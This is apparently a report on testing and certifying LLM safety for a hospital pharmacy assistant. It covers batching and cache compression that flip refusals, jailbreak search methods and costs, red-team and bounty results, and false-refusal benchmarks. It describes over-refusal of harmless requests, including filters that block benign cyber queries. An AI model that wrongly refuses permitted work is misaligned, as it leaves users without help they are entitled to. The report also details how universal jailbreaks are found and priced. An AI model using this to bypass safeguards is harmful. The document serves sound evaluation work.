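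Larsen concludes that one run per prompt is enough at temperature 0 and three at 0.3, but that higher temperatures need five or more. That advice is sound for finding out what a model usually does. A safety test also needs to show what the model occasionally does, and a majority verdict can hide this because it records a prompt with 16 refusals and 4 harmful answers as a refusal.

If a prompt draws the less common of two verdicts with probability $q$, and the runs are independent, the chance that $m$ runs reveal a flip is

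$$1 - q^m - (1-q)^m$$

For $q = 10\%$, five runs reveal the flip 41% of the time and 20 runs reveal it 88% of the time. For $q = 1\%$, the figures are 5% and 18%. The measured flip rate therefore rises with the number of runs, even if the system stays the same. A pass mark of "2% of prompts may flip" means little unless the certificate also gives the number of runs, and the pharmacy's five runs are a fairly lenient test.

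### How batching changes an answer without a random draw

Larsen's figures show that the same prompt often gives different text at temperature 0, even though there is no random draw. These differences start with how computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it stores each number with a limited count of digits. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

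A language model computes each token's score through sums with thousands of terms. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, usually splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece and then combines the totals. The best way to split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. With one request, the kernel has to cut the sum into many pieces to keep the whole processor busy, whereas with many requests it can give each part of the processor a different request and leave the sums whole. *CoRun* (2026) explains that changing the batch size therefore changes the order in which the kernel adds up the same request's numbers, which changes the rounding.

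The difference is usually too small to matter. But suppose that when the server handles a request alone, the opening of a refusal scores 12.31 and the opening of an answer scores 12.30. If a larger batch lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the model starts to answer instead of refusing. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two responses quickly diverge. *LLM-42* (2026) compared outputs from the same requests run alone and in batches, and found that most pairs shared almost no further stretch of text after the first differing token.

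Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes variation between identical runs to changes in server load, which determines the batch size and which users can't see or control. It argues that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. In its demonstration, a graphics processor multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and gets the same bits every time. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation, because a seed governs only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

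Gate 1 can therefore give misleading results. If the hospital runs its 200 prompts five times at night, one at a time on an idle server, it may get perfect agreement that disappears under daytime use. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens across ten configurations when requests were sent one by one with no reuse of earlier work. When the server reused stored results from earlier requests, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Each episode was a tool-use task of about ten requests, so one changed token could affect many later steps, and the experiment did not measure refusals. Still, an operator should repeat the prompts under realistic traffic, with the caches on and with different seeds, if that is how the system will run.

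### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar ran four studies on this question, all at temperature 0. The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored records. It compared each model's responses to the same prompts sent alone and in a batch, using both safety prompts and ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. Under automatic scoring, the label changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary ones, which seemed to show that safety behaviour was more fragile.

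After rescoring by hand, Kadadekar rejected 46 of the 63 apparent flips as scoring errors, such as cases where the model had only reworded its refusal. The corrected rate of 0.16% depends on one reviewer's judgement.

The difference between the two kinds of prompt disappeared in a larger study of 15 models and 127,224 records, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the others. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not explain which models were fragile. More flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than the other way (81). The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed under batching (correlation 0.91). Some of that correlation is automatic, since a verdict can hardly change while the text stays the same. Operators can therefore save work by comparing the texts first and sending only the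 ones that differ to a judge.

Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. Across 14,250 records there was no overall effect, though the study could reliably detect only a shift of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards the unsafe side. This imbalance is worth testing with more data, but it is weak evidence because only 22.1% of cases had log confirmation that the requests shared a batch.

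In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by taking 55 cases that had already shown a changed score and rerunning them on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With the standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed when the request was run in a batch instead of alone. With batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels or texts changed.

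That is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused these changes, at least on that server, but weak evidence about refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026), a self-published report from the same project, attributes only four of the 22 flips to jailbreak prompts. Ten were on questions that test for social bias and eight on questions that test truthfulness. The 40% flip rate also can't be used to estimate the rate for ordinary prompts, because the 55 cases were included for having flipped before.

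Batching looks like a smaller problem than temperature. Even Kadadekar's most fragile model flipped on only 2.39% of safety prompts, while Larsen's mean was 19.4% at temperature 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Larsen used three labels, five runs and a noisier judge. Those differences probably also explain part of why his rate at temperature 0 is much higher than Kadadekar's. Still, a hospital that wants fewer flips should lower the temperature before it adopts special kernels.

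### The price of identical text

Batch-invariant kernels have been slow. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These modes took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the load. Under the standard settings, however, changing only the load changed SGLang's answer on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

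*Detent* gets most of the speed back. Many fast kernels already process a request the same way in any batch, and the variation comes from the serving program switching between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch grows. *Detent* finds which of these choices depend on the batch and fixes them before deployment. Tuned for each load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. The guarantee holds only while the fixed values stay the same, so they would belong in the pharmacy's certificate along with the rest of the serving stack.

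An operator does not need identical text across runs for a gate that tests verdicts. However, identical text makes failures much easier to investigate, because an engineer can reproduce the exact response that a user complained about.

### Compressed caches and sudden loss of refusals

Repeating a test on one configuration does not show what happens when the operator changes a setting. Xu and colleagues studied one such change, compression of the key-value cache (the model's store of intermediate results). They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure was the share of prompts refused at 16-bit precision that the model complied with after compression.

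| Model | Precision | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% |

Qwen's refusals had begun to collapse at 6 bits. Gemma's fell by only 0.8% at 3 bits but almost disappeared at 2 bits, so a test at 3 bits would not have revealed the problem at 2 bits.

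Perplexity was a poor guide to refusal loss in both directions. As noted earlier, it barely moved for Mistral, while Llama's rose to 31.0 at 3 bits although the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity did show the damage in Qwen, where it grew about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, an increase any operator would have noticed.

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to rounding. With $b$ bits the cache can store $2^b$ levels, or 64 at 6 bits and four at 2 bits. A few positions hold much larger values than the rest. If all positions share one scale, the levels must be spaced far enough apart to cover the large values, and small signals elsewhere are lost in the rounding. Refusal seems to depend on a small number of such signals in some models, while perplexity averages over everything. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory.

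A certificate that gave the cache precision only as "8-bit" would not identify the risk, because it would cover settings with different effects on refusal. With vLLM's own 8-bit cache, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one number format and 7.1% in another. With simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced levels, it lost only 0.2%.

### Showing that two configurations behave alike

If the hospital wants to turn on a compressed cache and keep its certificate, it would have to show that the new configuration refuses about as often as the old one. Finding no statistically significant difference between the two wouldn't be enough, because a small enough test will almost never find one. Under that standard, the hospital would be more likely to pass if it ran a smaller test.

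Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The operator first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest change in the refusal rate that it is willing to ignore. If $\Delta$ is the true change, an ordinary test assumes that $\Delta = 0$ and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin, and claims sameness only if the data rule out both possibilities:

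$$\Delta \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \ge \delta$$

If each test has a 5% error allowance, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

If both configurations answer the same $n$ prompts, and $a$ refusals turn into answers while $b$ answers turn into refusals, the estimated change and its standard error are

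$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

and the 90% interval is roughly $\hat\Delta \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$. Three invented results, with a margin of 3 points, show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Harmful prompts | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Change in points (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
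|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | −8.0 (−17.1 to +1.1) | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 14 | 10 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.4) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 80 | 40 | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) | Yes | Yes |

The test with 50 prompts found no significant difference, yet it is compatible with a loss of 17 points. The test with 10,000 prompts found a real difference that is too small to matter by the hospital's own standard. (The formula counts prompts. Repeated runs of a prompt are not separate tests, for the reason given with the clustering correction.)

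The operator has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to pick one just wide enough to contain the interval. The margin should reflect how much harm a change would do. On harmful prompts, the hospital can reasonably ignore a rise in the refusal rate and limit only a fall, say to 1 point. On legitimate questions, it would ignore a fall and limit only a rise. In either case it needs only one of the two tests.

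Kadadekar grouped 15 models by type of safety training and found that the groups' average flip rates differed by at most 0.28 points, well inside a margin of 3 points. He still did not call the groups equivalent, because 15 models are too few to rule out a larger effect.

Verdicts on individual prompts can change even when the refusal rates of two runs are equivalent. In the test with 1,000 prompts, 24 verdicts changed, 14 of them from refusal to answer, although the rate hardly moved. If some of those 14 prompts concerned lethal doses, the hospital would want to read the answers regardless of the interval. So after a change to the serving stack, it makes sense to check the rate against a margin and review each prompt whose verdict changed.

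### Stable and unsafe

A configuration can pass Gate 1 by giving the same harmful answer every time. Xu and colleagues report that their results did not vary with the seed. Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache would therefore probably show few flips, even though it had lost nine tenths of its refusals. Only a comparison with the uncompressed version, or a separate test of harmful requests, would reveal the loss.

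Stability and safety can also move in opposite directions. Larsen found the fewest flips at temperature 0 but the lowest rate of compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. He suspects that the higher temperature produced more incoherent text that failed to answer the request, which would not be a good reason to prefer it.

Lowering the temperature to 0 and installing batch-invariant kernels would give each prompt the same verdict on every run, as long as the configuration stays the same. This would help if a prompt that used to draw a harmful answer in one run out of five now always drew a refusal, which may well happen. But a prompt that used to draw a harmful answer in four runs out of five will more likely draw one every time, in which case an attacker who finds it would succeed on the first try.

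## Adversarial trials: how hard is it to make the configuration fail?

Even an assistant that never changes its verdict may have a few prompts that always get a harmful answer. In Gate 2, testers try to find those prompts before an attacker does, and what a pass means depends on how they search.

With a fixed battery, testers send prompts they wrote beforehand, as the pharmacy did with its 300, and a pass means that the system withstood those prompts. An automated search builds new attacks until it has spent a set budget, so a pass means that a known amount of effort found no attack that worked. Testers can also hire skilled people (a red team) who read each reply and adapt their attacks. This comes closest to what a determined attacker would do, but a pass means only that these people failed in the time they had, and nobody can repeat the test exactly.

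### Writing the tests from a policy

The pharmacy's policy forbids help with poisoning, forgery and theft. A tester who finds poisoning the most alarming could easily write 280 prompts about it and 20 about everything else. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called POLARIS that instead derives tests from the text of a policy, so that each test traces back to a clause.

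A language model first splits each clause into single prohibitions. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. The model then rewrites each rule in first-order logic, a formal notation for general statements:

$$\forall x, y: \; P(x, y) \Rightarrow \text{Violation}(R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the rule and $P$ gives the conditions that break it. For the pharmacy's rule against forgery, $P$ might be "$x$ is a user, $y$ is a prescription, and the assistant helps $x$ to forge $y$". POLARIS joins the people, objects and actions from all the rules into one network, merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and adds links that a language model rates as plausible. A random path through the network gives a scenario, which may combine several rules, and a language model turns the scenario into a test prompt.

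Lu and colleagues applied this to 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. They produced at least one test for every rule, which they call 100% clause coverage. A batch of 28,660 prompts cost $70.52 and took just under five hours. Once the network exists, another thousand prompts cost $0.94.

Full coverage in this sense is a weak result, because one clean test of a rule is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on that rule. If the pharmacy's policy had 20 rules and the hospital wanted to bound the failure rate on each at 1%, it would need about 300 clean tests per rule, or 6,000 in all. At the price above, generating them with POLARIS would cost about $6, though running and judging them would cost more.

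Some of the test prompts also don't match the policy. In one experiment, 92.9% matched it, compared with 88.9% when a language model wrote prompts straight from the policy text. So about one prompt in 14 may have asked for something the policy allows, and a system that refused it would have earned credit for a false refusal.

On Mistral-7B, the POLARIS battery drew 13,722 harmful answers by one judge's count and 11,045 by another's. The best published battery drew 2,850 and 2,081. Part of that lead comes from POLARIS having more prompts, since many published sets hold only a few hundred. Lu and colleagues count failures because they want to expose as many as possible, but certification requires the failure rate. They also tested only small, older models with one request at a time, and they concede that the tests can be no better than the policy. If the pharmacy's policy omitted theft, for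 example, no test would cover it.

### Why a published battery loses its value

A developer can train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a public battery, and the same thing can happen by accident if the prompts appear in training text from the web. The score then improves even if the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded. Lu and colleagues say that such prompt sets end up measuring memorization. The error bounds also no longer apply, as happens when a developer patches a system and reruns the same battery.

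The usual remedy is to keep some prompts secret. Scale Labs scores models on FORTRESS, its test of both harmful answers and false refusals, using a private set of prompts alongside the public ones. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden prompts are any good. A certifier could avoid this problem by generating a new set of prompts for each test and publishing it afterwards, which is affordable at POLARIS's prices.

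A public battery is still useful for showing that a system withstands well-known attacks. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs publicly known jailbreaks against a system and reports a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share under attack. The gap can mislead when reported alone. A system that drops from 99% to 89% has a gap of 10 points, while one that drops from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5, even though the second gives far more unacceptable responses both with and without an attack.

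Results also go out of date quickly when developers change their safeguards without announcing it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its biology test vary from day to day, and interprets this as evidence of unannounced safeguard changes. A certificate therefore needs to include the test date as well as the model name.

### What a rate per attempt leaves out

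Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes some of the most current attack success rates. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models with private prompts and collects attacks through public contests. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and these are the figures for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
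| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Even at these rates, the formula for repeated attempts implies that an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of success after about 12 independent attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The average also hides differences between attackers. In one of Gray Swan's tallies, 4,508 people attacked 26 models, and 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% average therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the skilled attackers, whom a certifier should worry about most.

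A low average is also compatible with every model failing. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4% of attempts, and none of the 22 models escaped. (The institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models.)

Finally, a success rate per attempt gives an attack that works on one question about one chemical the same weight as an attack that works on nearly every question in the domain. The broader attack is far more useful to someone planning a weapon, who needs answers to many questions.

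### An automated search with a budget

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, built its July 2026 comparison around reusable attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models through the interfaces paying customers use, so the results include any filters the companies run. They assembled 67 known techniques, which combine in more than 100 million ways, and drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500 by hand.

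The battery held 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information and half stated a harmful aim more openly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the testers narrowed the field in stages:

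- They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least 4.
- They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
- They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and applied the three-quarters criterion.

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search:

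| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both sets of attacks used the same techniques on the same models, so a success rate depends heavily on who picks the attacks. The random attacks and the expert's did well in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively.

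The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence that these systems resist this type of attack. The testers first screened both at a medium reasoning setting, which usually makes a model easier to break, so the setup didn't favor them. But finding no universal attack in 1,000 random attempts only limits the share of universal attacks to about 0.3%, or up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The search also left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded these as too expensive, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

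FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "a model with no universal jailbreak here is not certified secure."

The biology results are open to some doubt because the automated judge missed many successful attacks. The cost estimates include no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but a human check of 600 responses found that the judge had missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the miss rate were the same for every attack, one that always worked in biology would score only about 67%, below the three-quarters mark. The rate must vary somewhat, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did reach that mark in biology. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

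### How to put a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 come from a simple division of the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, and could save money by dropping weak attacks early. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost for someone who tries an attack on 8 requests, continues only if it works on at least half of them, and needs 103 requests to confirm that it is universal:

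$$\text{cost} = c \times [\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,] \times \frac{1}{u} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of attacks that survive the first 8 requests, and $u$ is the share that pass both steps. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows if they are variations on one idea, since ten copies of one weakness are harder to find by chance than ten separate weaknesses. In an invented example, an attempt costs 2 cents, $s = 10\%$, $u = 2\%$ and $r = 2$. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, the attacker goes through 50 attacks, and multiplying by $r$ doubles the cost to $35.

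When a search finds nothing, $u$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then calculate as if the pool had held three universal jailbreaks, the most that such a search could plausibly miss, and get $14,200. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise this figure about tenfold without any change in the safeguards. Timm and colleagues interpret the $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but the formula gives an average. Someone who tries attacks in random order has about a 39% chance of finding one for half the average cost or less.

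### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0* with the comparison. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards. These must prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that could cause mass casualties. The list consists of the 67 techniques and their combinations, and FAR.AI plans to extend it as attacks and defences develop.

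The comparison's test method defines "reliably" as on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, and "operational" as specific enough to act on, with methods, quantities or steps. The threshold for "reliably" is lenient, since an attack that worked on 53 of 72 requests for help with explosives would not count, whereas one harmful answer would fail the pharmacy's Gate 2. The standard sets no number for "easily discovered", so two certifiers who searched for different lengths of time could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

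Timm and colleagues argue that a fail is more informative than a pass. A system that fails is behind the state of the art, because the defences needed to meet the standard are public and several developers already use them. Even after passing, a system may still be open to attacks that aren't on the list. The standard is therefore useful as a first screen, which lets an operator whose configuration fails fix it before paying for expert testing. The pharmacy would learn little from a pass by the underlying model, since the five domains don't cover forged prescriptions or stolen drugs.

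An assistant that refused everything would also meet the standard, which sets no limit on false refusals. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's cyber filters a larger safety margin than those of its earlier models, and that this margin blocks some harmless requests. Fable's clean record in cyber may therefore be partly the result of refusing legitimate requests, which the attack results don't measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish both the false-refusal rate and how easily people can bypass the safeguards for each deployment configuration.

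### Expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how much work its experts need to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. That is a 42-fold increase, so the two sources probably describe the same pair of models.

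In May 2026, the Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. This doesn't show that progress stopped at seven hours, because the model and probably the subject were different, and the attackers had also improved. The reporter watched the team use a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts, so its work isn't purely manual.

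The time varies just as much between subjects. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a certificate that listed only the longer time would be misleading. Capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so an operator cannot assume that a more capable model resists better. Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

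Every system that the team tested eventually broke. A pass mark requiring that experts never succeed would therefore have failed them all, and a workable one has to set a time. Suppose that a team has the same chance of success in every hour of work, and that the average time to a break is $M$ hours. The chance that $T$ hours pass without a break is $e^{-T/M}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$M \approx \frac{T}{3}$$

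so 21 hours without a break would support a claim that the average is at least 7 hours. The assumption is generous to the system, because experts learn as they go and their chance of success probably rises. A single figure such as "six hours" comes from one team's success on one model, so the true average could be much shorter or longer.

### Bounties and what counts as a failure

A bounty programme pays anyone who finds a successful attack, which brings in more people than any red team can employ. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 contests since September 2024. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't attract or deter them. In the November 2026 contest, which tested 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most robust, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

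Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes on security reports to companies. Its announcement doesn't include the hours spent testing, the payouts or the results. A programme must report at least the hours to be useful as evidence, because a month without reports could mean that the safeguards held or that nobody tried to break them.

An open programme also receives findings of very different importance, so it needs a rule for which ones count. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale that runs from 0 to 4. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four points:

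- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores together set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets level 0, whatever its other scores. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could, but the same output today would get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. So a pass mark of "no finding above level 1" would become easier to meet as public tools improved, even if the assistant's behaviour stayed the same.

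Outside experts can't always publish what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain of non-disclosure agreements and of opaque reviews by companies with a reason to play down the results. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI. But the problem they describe would bias the public record towards passes, so before testing starts, a certifier should insist on the right to publish.

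### Cost or success rate as the pass mark

An attack success rate is easy to calculate, and the error bounds described earlier apply to it. It works well for comparing two versions of a configuration on the same private battery of attacks. It has a serious flaw as a pass mark because it averages over attacks, while an attacker can choose the most effective one. An operator could halve the measured rate by adding an equal number of attacks that never work. FAR.AI's random attacks contained many techniques that contributed little or nothing, and its expert left them out.

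Cost-to-break has the same flaw in a milder form. In the invented example above, adding an equal number of attacks that never work would raise the cost from $35 to $51. The increase is less than double because the attacker drops each useless attack after 8 attempts. Cost is still relevant to security because a high enough cost deters some attackers and gives the operator time to notice the rest. But the figure depends on the method used to estimate it. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24. The estimate is $206 for an attacker who screens attacks first and $954 for one who tests every attack in full. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every method that Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are better for comparing systems than for setting a limit in dollars.

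Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The formula multiplies everything by the price of an attempt, so if a provider doubled its charges, its model would seem twice as hard to break. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has the tools, and they exclude wages. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next attacker can find it for almost nothing.

Counting effort in attempts and expert hours would remove the effect of prices. The pharmacy could keep its 300 private prompts for checking each update. Before release, it could also run a search of, say, 50,000 attempts and fail the assistant if any single attack worked on more than a tenth of the forbidden requests. If the assistant passed, the hospital could pay for 20 hours of expert work under the same accounts, filters and suspension rules that real users would have. The certificate would then give the number of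 attempts and hours, who the experts were, and the most successful attack found.

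## Harmless-request tests: what does the configuration wrongly refuse?

If the pharmacy's assistant fails under expert attack and the hospital tightens its restrictions, Gate 3 measures how many legitimate questions the new version refuses. The count depends heavily on which requests the battery includes.

### How testers write harmless prompts

XSTest (2023) was the first test set devoted to false refusal. Its 250 safe prompts, written by hand and checked by experts, use words that also appear in dangerous requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a prompt, "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

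Models wrongly refuse harmless requests when training has taught them to react to a request's wording instead of its meaning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals that opened with a stock apology, and the model then declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they cut the apology and trained the model only on the reasons for refusing, it gave the instructions.

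Among later test sets, OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and many researchers use its hard subset of 1,319. EVOREFUSE uses an automated search to find harmless prompts that models refuse, much as an attacker would search for jailbreaks.

The simplest of these prompts are a fairly easy test because their subject, such as a balloon, is plainly harmless. A harmless prompt is a harder test when it shares its subject with a harmful one. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless prompt of this kind. For example, if the harmful prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime, the harmless one might ask for a historical account of it. Three language models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response to each harmful prompt contains usable information. Each answer is decided by majority vote, and the risk score is the share of yes answers. Another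 model checks how many of the harmless prompts the system refuses.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the models with both results, 13.0 out of 100, but it refused 21.1% of the twins. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% but had a risk score of 74.4. Claude Opus 4 in thinking mode had a better balance, with a risk score of 24.8 and 1.9% of twins refused. All three are older models, and Scale AI lists no false-refusal scores for recent ones.

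Testers can also start from professional work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) fills templates for protein-design tasks with real proteins from public databases. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian collection, takes its scenarios from professional codes of ethics and pairs each request that conflicts with a code with a legitimate counterpart. For the pharmacy, the record of questions its own staff have asked is an even better source, but it would have to remove patients' details first.

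### Who decides that a request is legitimate

A refusal is only false if the request was legitimate, so someone has to label every prompt before the test. Weidener and colleagues did this with fixed rules. A task about a human protein with no biosecurity flag counts as harmless. A task about a protein from certain dangerous pathogens counts as borderline, and one about the most tightly controlled pathogens or about toxins counts as dual-use, meaning it could serve good or harmful ends.

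Anyone can apply these rules and get the same labels. But the labels depend only on the protein, and the purpose of the work can matter more. One dual-use prompt is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could well be a step towards a treatment.

People will disagree about some requests even when they know the purpose. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tests whether models help users get round unjust or absurd rules, such as a rule that forces a nurse to report a sick child for deportation. Its written checks require that the facts in the prompt show the injustice, whatever the user says about it, and that no reasonable reading would make the rule legitimate. A further check is whether a person in that situation might really resort to the evasion, or whether the need for it comes from the user's own poor planning.

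Checks like these make the labels more consistent, but they can't settle the disagreement. Under the guidelines, a democratically enacted law can still count as unjust. A reader who thinks the nurse should obey such a law anyway would call the model's refusal correct.

Scoring disputed prompts separately is simpler. The PHTest set contains 2,027 harmless prompts and 1,149 controversial ones, and Jordan (2026) kept the two groups apart in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the harmless prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Pooling them would have given a false-refusal rate of 10.9%, almost twice the rate on the harmless prompts alone.

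The pharmacy could ask two pharmacists to label its questions independently. Any questions they disagree on would go on a separate list, which would be reported in the certificate but not counted toward the 3% mark. The labels, like the pass mark, have to be fixed before the test starts.

### Which test sets still separate models

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public sets to six models, once each. Two language models from other companies judged every reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges agreed. The table shows the results for three harmless sets, with the harmful requests in HarmBench for comparison. The last row adds the requests that Anthropic's classifier blocked before Opus 5 could finish an answer.

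| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
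| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |

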